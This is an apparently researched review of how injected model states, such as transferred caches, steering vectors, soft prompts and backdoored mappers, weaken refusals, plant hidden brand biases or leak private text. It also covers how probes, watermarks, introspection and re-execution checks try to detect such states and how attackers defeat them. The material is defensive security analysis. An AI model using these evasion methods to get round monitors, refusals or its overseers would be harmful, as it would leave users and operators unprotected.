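Transferring a cache between models can also change whether the target refuses a request. Baser and colleagues tested 24 combinations, three pairs of models with eight mappers each, on 240 harmful requests. With an ordinary source and no attack, the transfer significantly raised the share of requests that the target answered in 13 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points. It lowered the share in five combinations, four of them with Llama models. Transfer alone therefore makes refusals less predictable but doesn't always weaken them.

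When the source was a public copy that somebody had altered to remove its refusals, the target answered more harmful requests in all 24 combinations, by 16.3 to 45.4 points. One such source answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B normally refuses, and Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them after the transfer. An operator could load a copy like this by mistake, or receive caches from a company that uses one. General tests would probably not reveal that an altered source had replaced the ordinary one. Qwen3-32B scored 69.4% on general knowledge with the altered source and 71.2% with the ordinary one, both well below the 79.2% it scored without any transfer.

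Transferring caches between models also helped an attacker with access to all the weights. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an automated text attack succeeded on 37.5% of 40 requests when the model processed the prompt itself, and on up to 92.5% when it received the cache through a mapper.

The mapper is also a file that someone could tamper with. The researchers made backdoored versions that weakened refusals only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the trigger was absent, the target answered fewer harmful requests with one of these versions than with a clean mapper, so an operator who compared the two might choose the backdoored one.

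### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues first tried adding examples of refusals to a mapper's training data. With an altered source, this lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-32B answered from 51.6% to about 32%, still above the 20.5% it answered without a transfer. They argue that the source's cache already contains a decision to comply, which the mapper translates.

Their main defence, HandoffGuard, is a small network that corrects the translated cache before the target uses it. Training minimises

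average over prompts x of KL( p(y | C_T(x)) ‖ p(y | G(M(C_S(x)))) )

where G is the correction and y is the beginning of the answer. The target should therefore reply as it would have if it had read the prompt itself. In training, the source is sometimes the ordinary model and sometimes an altered one without refusals. A stricter version of the guard also trains against deliberate disturbances. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each target answered:

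| Target | Reading for itself | Altered source, no guard | Standard guard | Strict guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |

The standard guard brought the rates close to normal with almost no loss of ability, and it kept most of the time saved by the transfer. The strict guard refused too often, and with Llama it rejected 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. Both guards were trained and tested against the same altered source, so their effect on an unfamiliar one is unknown.

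The strict version of HandoffGuard reduced the "Hacked!" rate from 29.6% to zero, but it did this by refusing 94% of the tasks that contained a planted instruction and 18% of those that did not. HandoffGuard did not restore the hardened model's ability to ignore planted instructions. Refusing is safer than obeying, but it lets an attacker easily disrupt the assistant by planting an instruction in a web page.

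An attacker who had the guard's weights could also defeat it. When the researchers retrained the source with the strict guard in place, the three targets answered between 73.3% and 87.5% of harmful requests. When they did the same retraining without access to the guard, the rate was only 12.1% with Qwen and 9.2% with Llama. The guard therefore has to stay secret, which is difficult for anyone who wants to publish a complete open-weight system.

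HandoffGuard corrects the likely effect of a cache but does not establish who sent it, so Baser and colleagues also recommend authenticating the source. A manifest could confirm that the cache came from the expected small model and not from a secretly substituted one. This check would not have prevented the 44.2% result, in which every component was genuine and the only malicious element was a sentence in a document.

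### Private text in shared caches

A cache that agents exchange can reveal the text it was computed from. Baser and colleagues used caches translated for Qwen3-32B to recover 94.6% of the tokens in 500 invented private records, including every name, number and diagnosis. An attacker needs only the intercepted cache and the public target model.

*LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformation that each agent applies to its cache before sending it. One network is trained to reconstruct the private input from the cache, while the transformation is trained to prevent this and keep the cache useful for the task. In a test with four Qwen3-4B agents, the success rate of attacks on private information fell from 87.1% to 21.6%, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

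LCGuard protects confidentiality and does not check for tampering or unsafe behaviour. It could even make monitoring harder. Without it, any text that an attacker could recover from a shared cache could also be recovered by the host and passed to a text monitor. The recovered text would not prove that the rest of the cache matched it, but it would be better than no text. An operator who uses LCGuard would need to log the original text separately.

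### How widely operators use these methods

Reusing a cache in the model that computed it is routine. Zhang and colleagues report that vLLM, whose users include Cloudflare and IBM, shares caches between requests by default. Position-independent reuse, which their attack requires, is less established, but the commercial product LMCache offers it.

Transfer between different models is much newer. Baser and colleagues cite NVIDIA's August 2026 mapper and a hosted transfer service that a company described in November 2026, but they give no figures for how many operators use either. Coding assistants already delegate reading to smaller models, which normally return text that the main model then has to read.

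## Detecting an injected state from inside the model

An altered cache or a steering vector may leave no trace in the transcript, but it changes the model's activations, which a host with white-box access can record. Altered activations are hard to recognise because ordinary ones also vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers have tried comparing activations with labelled examples, asking the model whether anything is wrong, and translating activations into words. A host can also rerun the logged text and look for differences.

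### How an activation monitor works

A developer who wants to detect harmful conversations first collects labelled examples, say 1,000 in which the model helps with a harmful request and 1,000 in which it does not. The developer runs the model on all of them, records the activation h at a chosen layer, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. The result is a linear probe. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) gives w·h + b = 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (0, 1) gives −2 and 0.12. The developer then sets an alarm threshold using harmless conversations that were not part of the training, for example so that only 1% of them exceed it.

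The model already computes the activation h, so checking it takes about 4,096 multiplications if h has 4,096 entries, far fewer than running a separate classifier. According to *Activation Monitoring* (2024), simple probes are competitive with strong text classifiers, and the two kinds of monitor make uncorrelated errors. If each independently misses 10% of harmful conversations, 1% get past both.

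Unlike a text monitor, a probe can classify two conversations with identical text differently if someone steered the model in one of them, because adding αv to the activation changes the probe's score, w·h + b, by α(w·v). With the probe above, αv = (1, 0) raises the score by 2, but αv = (1, 2) leaves it unchanged. A probe trained to recognise harm is therefore not a general detector of injected vectors. The probe also has to read a layer at or after the point of injection, because earlier layers' activations at that position are computed before the vector is added.

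### When the written evidence is missing

Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

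*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Some of the text in such experiments gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform. When the researchers filtered out the activations at those tokens, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. On models they trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

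This is worrying for injected states, which come with no written instruction. A probe that has learned to recognise an instruction to underperform could miss a steering vector with the same effect. However, the study is only indirect evidence because its models had altered weights. A steering vector changes activations directly, which could make it easier or harder for a probe to detect.

Probes also seem to be poor at predicting what a model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three kinds of internal measurement as early warnings. Their probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999) but were worse at predicting harmful behaviour (0.801). The behaviour predictions were only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained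 a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, that advantage disappeared in five of six cases.

Another measurement perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original, but raised no alarm in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. Detecting an injection may be easier in one respect, because it requires recognising an abnormal activation rather than predicting an action. Researchers have also defeated activation monitors in published tests, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

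### How detectable a steering vector should be

*Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025, revised 2026) calculates how easy an injection should be to detect in an idealised case. Suppose that unsteered activations for similar prompts follow a bell curve around an average μ. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Steering shifts the activation to h′ = h + αv. For a detector that knows v, the best possible score is

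s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

This measures how far the activation has moved along v, giving less weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of standard deviations by which steering raises the score:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the simplest case, Σ is the identity matrix, so every entry varies independently with variance 1. If v has length 2, then vᵀv = 4 and SNR = 2α. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the clean average. The detector then catches a fraction of injections equal to 1 − Φ(3.09 − SNR), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z.

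| Steering strength α | SNR | Injections detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |

Detection improves steeply once the vector is strong enough. The ordinary variation of activations along v matters just as much. If their variance along v were 16 instead of 1, the SNR at α = 2 would fall from 4 to 1, and the detection rate would fall from 82% to 2%.

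These figures apply only if the detector knows the direction v, which a host looking for an unfamiliar injection does not. The host could instead measure the total squared distance between the activation and μ. With 4,096 entries, that distance averages 4,096 for unsteered activations, with a standard deviation of about 91. Steering at α = 2 adds only 4² = 16 to that average, so detection at the same false-alarm rate falls from 82% to about 0.2%.

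### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa also trained seven chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect injected vectors and name the concept each represented. They made vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for neutral words from the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread". In half of the training examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained a random vector or no vector, and the correct answer for both was that the model had detected nothing.

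They then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training, by injecting a vector and asking a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
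| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in this test's 125 clean trials, but a detector with a 2.4% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. In a separate test that varied where the vector was added, Gemma gave false alarms on 4% to 6% of clean inputs. Even a 2% rate would be a problem for a busy service, because if one conversation in 10,000 were steered, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

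As the formula predicts, detection rose steeply with strength. Gemma detected none of the injections at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Direction mattered too. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to vectors made by the training method:

| Similarity to the training method's vectors | Detected by Gemma |
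|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 89% to 96% |
| 0.70 | 64% |
| 0.24 to 0.29 | 1% to 9% |
| 0.00 (random direction) | 0% |

The model had therefore learned to recognise a particular family of vectors, and high detection rates on that family don't guarantee high rates on others. The models failed to detect random directions partly because they were trained to ignore them. That training makes sense in a study of whether models can recognise concepts, but it would be a poor choice for a safety monitor, because Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals.

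In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turned the vectors for different concepts towards a shared direction. Their average similarity to it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75 by the last layer. The untrained model transformed the vectors in a similarly predictable way but towards a different direction, so training seems to have redirected an existing process.

Learning to report steering did not help the models resist it. In one test, the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before it. The smallest increase was in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24.2% to 28.6%, and the largest was in Gemma, from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

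The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before training and 23% after. Under the strongest steering, it complied with 19% before training and 55% after. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling the training's changes down by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. The experiments compare trained models with untrained ones, so they do not separate the effect of learning to detect steering from the effect of fine-tuning in general, which can also weaken refusals.

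A deployed detector would face a harder task than this one. The researchers injected each vector into the same prompt that asked about injections. In practice, someone might steer a model only while it answers a shopping question, and the vector might be gone by the time the host asks about injections.

### Asking models that have had no such training

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released in 2025, put similar questions to Claude models that had not been trained to detect steering. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a steered model might otherwise work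 out the answer from its own words. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

The fairest comparison with this 20% is the trained Qwen model's 71.2% rate of naming the concept, not its 95.5% detection rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the models and scoring differ. Claude Opus 4.1 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

Some failures were obvious to a reader. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

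The explanation in the prompt also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept. A host that asked this question routinely would get many false alarms.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported between 4% and 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B reported between 4% and 32% and named the right concept at most 13% of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". This suggests that a model can detect a disturbance without access to its content,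 so an auditor should give little weight to the model's description of it.

Steered models also agreed with claims unrelated to their own injection. At many layers, they were as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that they had. At one of the better layers, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These answers weaken the case for introspection, but they could still be useful for monitoring, because if an unsteered model reliably says no to an absurd question, a yes is evidence that something has changed.

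The models' activations contained more evidence of an injection than their answers did. When the models answered that there was no injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. A probe on the middle layers might therefore detect injections that the model does not report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) likewise reports moderate detection with no false alarms, and finds that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a model into an assistant.

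### Putting activations into words

The translators described earlier for soft prompts need the soft prompt itself. A natural language autoencoder can describe any activation from the layer it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser V, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training minimises

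average over h of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description is good if the activation can be recovered from it. The autoencoders in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions changed when they steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On all six sets of test questions, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered the model towards the idea and less often when they steered it away. This included sets where the model's own answers never mentioned testing, so the descriptions revealed an effect of steering that a reader of the transcript would have missed. However, the researchers knew which idea to search for, and a host looking for an unknown vector would not.

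Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect such errors, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

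*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports this argument with an experiment on one published autoencoder. The experiment used the reconstructor in place of a human reader, which should make the test generous because the reconstructor's output can be compared with the real activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against descriptions that differed from it by one false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. A description might therefore show that a conversation is about shopping without reliably showing which brand the model favours.

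The method also takes too much computation for a host to screen all its traffic, though a host could use it to investigate a suspicious conversation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer for a 1,000-token answer means generating half a million tokens.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training that includes answering questions with known answers and predicting the text before or after the token an activation came from. The research programme MATS reports that the best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on all four auditing tasks tested, and were the best method overall on three.

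*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that oracles made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. This would be especially unhelpful for detecting an injected state, because the nearby text contains nothing about it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vagueness and invented answers.

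### Activation watermarking

An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model developed by itself, which an attacker with a copy of the model may also be able to find. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the host instead uses a secret key to choose a random direction. It then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along this direction when an answer breaks a rule and away from it otherwise. This watermark marks a type of behaviour, unlike the cache watermark described earlier, which identifies who sent a cache.

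For each token t of the answer, the monitor computes the cosine similarity c_t between the activation and the secret direction w:

c_t = (h_t · w) / (‖h_t‖ ‖w‖)

It then averages the results, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Fine-tuning pushes harmful answers towards high values of c_t while keeping the next-token distribution close to the original model's.

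Aremu and colleagues tested the method with text attacks, setting every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 1%. When attackers knew how the monitors worked but not the secret key, at least 79% of harmful answers escaped each of the other monitors. Watermarking cut that share by more than half. Against attacks designed without regard to the monitor, it still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers, compared with between 33% and 86% for an ordinary probe trained on the same data.

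The host can also assign a different secret direction to each rule. One test used 20 invented people whose private information the model had memorised. When an answer revealed someone's information, the monitor identified the person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

It is unclear how well watermarking would work on an injected state. If a steered model gives a dangerous answer, the watermark might appear regardless of what caused the answer. But the injected vector could also disrupt the link that fine-tuning created between the behaviour and the watermark. A mild preference for a brand would not trigger a watermark unless the host had trained one for it.

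### Running the logged text again

A re-execution check tests whether the text of a conversation was the model's only input. The host records activations during the original run. An auditor later feeds the logged prompt and answer through the same model, with nothing injected, and compares the new activations with the recorded ones at each position. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process a known answer all at once. Using this check to confirm that a host ran the stated model on the stated input is a form of inference verification.

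In the earlier two-entry example, steering turned an activation of (0.5, 4) into (3.5, 4). The second run gives (0.5, 4) again. Subtracting this from the recorded (3.5, 4) leaves (3, 0), the steering vector. At later positions and layers, the difference also includes the effects of earlier changes.

Comparing against a second run works without knowing v because the auditor doesn't have to allow for ordinary variation between prompts. The second run replaces the average μ with the exact activation that this text should produce, so clean runs differ only by rounding. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. Over 4,096 entries, the squared distance between two clean runs averages 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Steering at α = 0.5 with a vector of length 2 adds 1, which is over 100 standard deviations. The detector that used v but had no second run could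 barely detect the same injection.

Rounding differences on real servers may be larger, for example when the second run uses different hardware or processes a different number of requests at once. The host would have to measure these differences on clean conversations before setting a threshold.

Storing activations takes about 8 kilobytes per token for each layer of a model with a width of 4,096. It takes less space to store the random numbers that the software used to choose each token. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model names a brand whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the brand's probability, which is 20% normally and 40% under steering. If the log shows that the number was 0.3 and the model named the brand, that is evidence that something other than the text affected the answer, because the unsteered model would not have named it.

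Such a mismatch occurs whenever the number falls between 0.2 and 0.4, or in one answer out of five. The table compares this with the earlier method, which used only the text of the answers:

| Rate when steered (clean rate 20%) | Average answers for 1,000 to 1, text only | Average answers until the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | about 5,700 | 50 |
| 25% | about 940 | 20 |
| 40% | 66 | 5 |

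A rounding difference can also change a choice when the random number is very close to the boundary, so an auditor would want several mismatches before drawing a conclusion. All these figures come from calculations for simple cases, not from measurements on deployed systems.

A host can check a random 1% of conversations by repeating them, instead of repeating every one. An injection that affects 300 conversations then has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one check, while one that affects a single conversation has only a 1% chance.

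When the check finds a difference, the auditor still has to work out what it does. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might help. Using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, the team subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. This might also work on the difference between a steered run and a clean one, though the experiments were about changes to the weights.

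Some differences are legitimate. The check would flag a company's own steering vector unless the auditor repeated the run with that vector included. It would also flag a cache reused after different text or translated from another model. If a client sent embeddings instead of text, the auditor would have no text to run.

Re-execution does not detect a backdoor in the weights because the second run reproduces it, so an auditor needs a different model for comparison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) create one by training a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy does not learn the backdoor, and the two models' activations differ sharply when the trigger appears. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger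 scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on one measure.

This method would probably miss a steering vector that is always on, because the copy would learn its effect along with everything else. Re-execution with the original weights would detect it easily.

### What access each method needs

| Method | To set it up | For each check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and the model's activations on them | Activations from the conversation |
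| Model trained to report steering | Ability to inject vectors and train the weights | A written question and answer |
| Question to an untrained model | Nothing | A written question and answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations on a large body of text, and training of two model copies | Recorded activations |
| Activation oracle | Activations paired with questions or nearby text, and training of a language model | Recorded activations |
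| Activation watermark | Ability to train the weights, and a secret key | Activations and the key |
| Re-execution | The same weights and similar software | Logged tokens, with recorded activations or random numbers |

A host can use any of these methods to look for injections by a client or supplier. Its records are much weaker evidence about its own conduct, because it could log activations from a clean run and send the customer the output of a steered one. The customer, who has only black-box access, can question the model, but a host that steers secretly could switch the vector off whenever the customer asks about steering.

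## Open-weight deployment: who can inject and who can check

Re-running a logged conversation can reveal an injected state, but someone must have the weights, a log and a reason to look. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but whether anyone also has a log and a reason to look depends on who runs the model and who supplies the vectors.

| Situation | Who controls the injected state | Who could check it | Who bears the harm |
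|---|---|---|---|
| A person runs the model at home | That person | Only that person | Anyone the person uses the answers against |
| A company hosts the model with third-party files | The author of the file | The company, and the platform that distributes the file | The company's customers |
| A server accepts vectors from customers | The customer | The company that runs the server | Anyone the customer uses the answers against, and other customers if the server crashes |

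### A private user

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can supply any vector they like. They can override refusals with a soft prompt or use a little compute to remove the refusal direction from the weights. The developer cannot recall the weights, and only the person who wanted the change could run the detection methods described earlier.

Injection adds little danger here, because the same user could fine-tune the model to get similar behaviour. The main risk comes from the user having the weights. Safeguards have to come earlier, in the developer's tests of how the model behaves after tampering, or later, when the user acts on the answers in a way other people can notice.

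A private user who loads a steering file from a stranger can also be the victim. They are in the same position as a company that does so, but usually have less time to test the file.

### A company that loads other people's files

Many people share steering vectors on Hugging Face, a public platform for models and related files. Yan and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a malicious file there with an attractive description. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and consumer hardware. They don't have to know which model a victim uses, because they can prepare a version for each popular model.

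The researchers audited eight open-source libraries for making or loading such files, including IBM's activation-steering, llama.cpp's control vectors, and vLLM-Lens, which is hosted in a UK government GitHub account.

| Finding | Libraries |
|---|---|
| No digital signatures | 8 of 8 |
| No hash checks | 8 of 8 |
| Loading a file can run code | 4 of 8 |
| A file can read and change the residual stream at any layer | 8 of 8 |
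| No limit on the size of the added vector | 8 of 8 |
| Access to other files on the computer | 7 of 8 |
| No logging or anomaly detection while the model runs | 8 of 8 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a digital signature also proves who published it. Without either, a company cannot confirm that it has the file the author uploaded. The missing logs are the most direct cause of a blind spot. The library adds a vector to the residual stream without recording it, so even the company running the model may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

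Yan and colleagues attribute the four cases of code execution to pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Their table doesn't fully support this, because it lists only GGUF and JSON for one of the four, EasySteer, and those formats normally store just data.

The file described earlier, which promoted Tesla in one Llama model while strengthening refusals, was one of 30 that the researchers tested, covering five models and six brands. The averages across all of them were:

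| | No file | Honest file | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to shopping questions that name the brand | 33% | 32% | 82% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 72% | 98% | 98% |

In each of the five models, the malicious file produced exactly the same refusal rate as a benign one. With Mistral 7B, both files raised the rate from 16% to 100%.

The paper's headline attack success rate, "up to 97.8%", counts every answer that names the brand, but models often name famous brands anyway. Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned Nike in 60% of its answers without any file. The file increased the share of answers naming the brand by between 18 percentage points, for Adidas in Qwen 2.5 14B, and 87 points, for Mercedes in Llama 3.1 8B. The percentages suggest that the researchers asked about 45 questions per brand, so the smallest increases are uncertain, but the overall effect is clear. The file often changed the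 tone as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of Coca-Cola mentions that were positive rose from 42% to 96%.

Yan and colleagues also propose Scrubbing, a defence that works while the model runs. It suppresses abnormal changes to the activations and corrects how they develop from layer to layer, without retraining or a list of known bad files. It reduced the attack success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested.

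Ideally, the defence would return the model to its clean rate, not to zero. For example, if it cut the 97.8% rate at which Llama 3.1 8B names Coca-Cola by four-fifths, the model would name the brand in about 20% of its answers, compared with 27% when no file is loaded. A much stronger defence would create a bias against the brand. A legitimate steering vector also changes activations in ways the model would not by itself, so a company would have to confirm that Scrubbing preserves the intended effect.

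### A server that accepts vectors from its customers

The server program vLLM can accept embeddings from clients, but the option is off by default. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends it when another system, such as an image encoder or a document search tool, has already produced the embeddings. The purposes NVIDIA lists for it include privacy, specialised embedding models and the reuse of frequently needed embeddings. An operator could presumably also use it for compressed prompts.

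The same option accepts a soft prompt that overrides refusals. To make useful embeddings, a customer needs the model's embedding layer or a compatible one, so the option mainly suits open-weight models. Many such customers could run a small model themselves. A company's server gives them the computing power for a larger one, and also lets the company monitor them.

That company's text filter may have no text to check. According to vLLM's description of its input format, a request that carries only embeddings contains no token IDs, and it includes the prompt's text only "if available". Without that text, an input classifier can't assess the request. An output classifier can still check the answer, but the host loses the advantage of assessing it together with the prompt.

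When a chat message mixes embeddings with text, vLLM puts placeholder tokens where the embeddings belong and records which positions contain real tokens. A host could use this record to measure how much of a prompt is unreadable, then reject the request or examine the answer more strictly.

NVIDIA's NIM software does not accept text and embeddings in the same request, and it may report a prompt length of zero tokens. Its Dynamo software accepts both but, according to NVIDIA, ignores the text, so a filter that reads the text would be checking words the model never processed. A host can avoid this by rejecting requests that contain both.

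The logs may be no more informative. vLLM does not log requests by default. If an operator turns request logging on, vLLM records each request's identifier, settings and any adapter it uses at the normal log level. It records prompt text and token IDs only at the debug level, and logging the model's answers requires a separate setting. An earlier version also printed the shape of any embeddings, from which an auditor could learn the number of vectors but not their contents.

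Embeddings made from ordinary text are the easiest for a host to check, because it can recover the text itself. The embedding layer is a lookup table, so each of these embeddings exactly matches a row. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a client looks up the embeddings for a question about France's capital and sends them to the server. The host could compare each vector it receives with the table and log the matching tokens, and any vector without an exact match did not come from the table.

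This check is stricter than reading a soft prompt through its nearest tokens, which Khashabi and colleagues showed to be unreliable. The small shifts that Li, Fung and colleagues used would not change the nearest tokens but would break the exact match. The check would also flag image embeddings and compressed prompts, so a host that supports these needs another way to verify them.

Exact matching also weakens the argument that embeddings protect privacy. If a host with the model can recover the customer's text, converting it to embeddings hides very little. A customer who wants privacy from the host has to transform the vectors further, which makes them unreadable to the host's monitor too.

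NVIDIA describes a possible compromise in which a separate proxy checks each request, converts its text into embeddings and forwards them to the model. If the host runs the proxy, it can monitor the prompt as text there, but if the customer runs it, the host still receives only vectors.

The log and the model's input can also differ by accident. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, clients may give a picture their own identifier so that the server doesn't have to reprocess it if the picture is sent again. If two customers choose the same identifier for different pictures, the server uses the first picture it received for both. The second customer's transcript then contains the picture they sent, but the model's answer is about the first customer's picture. vLLM advises clients to use random identifiers. If a client leaves the identifier out, the server avoids the problem by using a hash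 of the picture instead.

### Software flaws in the embeddings option

*CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in vLLM's option that became public in November 2025. Malformed embeddings could make the server write outside the memory it had reserved for them, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. This and the other best-known security problems with the option don't involve changing a model's behaviour.

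The first fix turned the option off by default but did not correct the underlying error, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) and a later NVD entry. Servers whose operators had turned the option on therefore remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0, which added the missing checks. Older vLLM documentation already lists the option as off by default, so the fix may have made the server enforce an existing setting.

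Two more flaws followed:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes how a request containing only embeddings could crash servers running certain models, until version 0.24.0.
- Rapid7 reports that embeddings arriving at the same time could interfere with the new checks and let malformed data through, until version 0.26.0.
A related flaw, which became public on the same day as the original one, involved embeddings for pictures and other media. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), embeddings of the wrong shape could crash the server even if the model wasn't meant to accept them.

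The original flaw and the one Rapid7 reports are memory-safety bugs, in which bad data makes a program misuse memory. The flaw in versions before 0.24.0 is simpler. An internal check fails and shuts down the whole server. None of these reports describes a model giving different answers because of the embeddings.

Fixing the bugs does not stop induced behaviour either. vLLM's loading code checks that the operator has enabled the option and that the data is a valid array of ordinary decimal numbers. A soft prompt that overrides refusals would pass these checks because its format is valid.

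Size limits don't help much against soft prompts, which are small. vLLM's default limit for embeddings is 2 gibibytes, enough for about 131,000 positions at a width of 4,096 and four bytes per number. A soft prompt with 20 vectors takes up only about 330 kilobytes. The limit protects the server's memory, as its developers intended.

### Measures that a host can take

Signatures and hashes would detect a file that someone altered after its publication, but not one that was malicious when its original author signed and published it. Signatures still have some value in that case, because a platform can trace the author's other files and remove them.

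A data-only file format cannot run code when it is loaded, which prevents a steering file from taking over the computer that loads it. vLLM loads model weights from safetensors, a data-only format, when those files are available, but by default it falls back to an older PyTorch format when they are missing. The malicious file that Yan and colleagues built relied on code that ran during loading, so a data-only format would have blocked it in that form.

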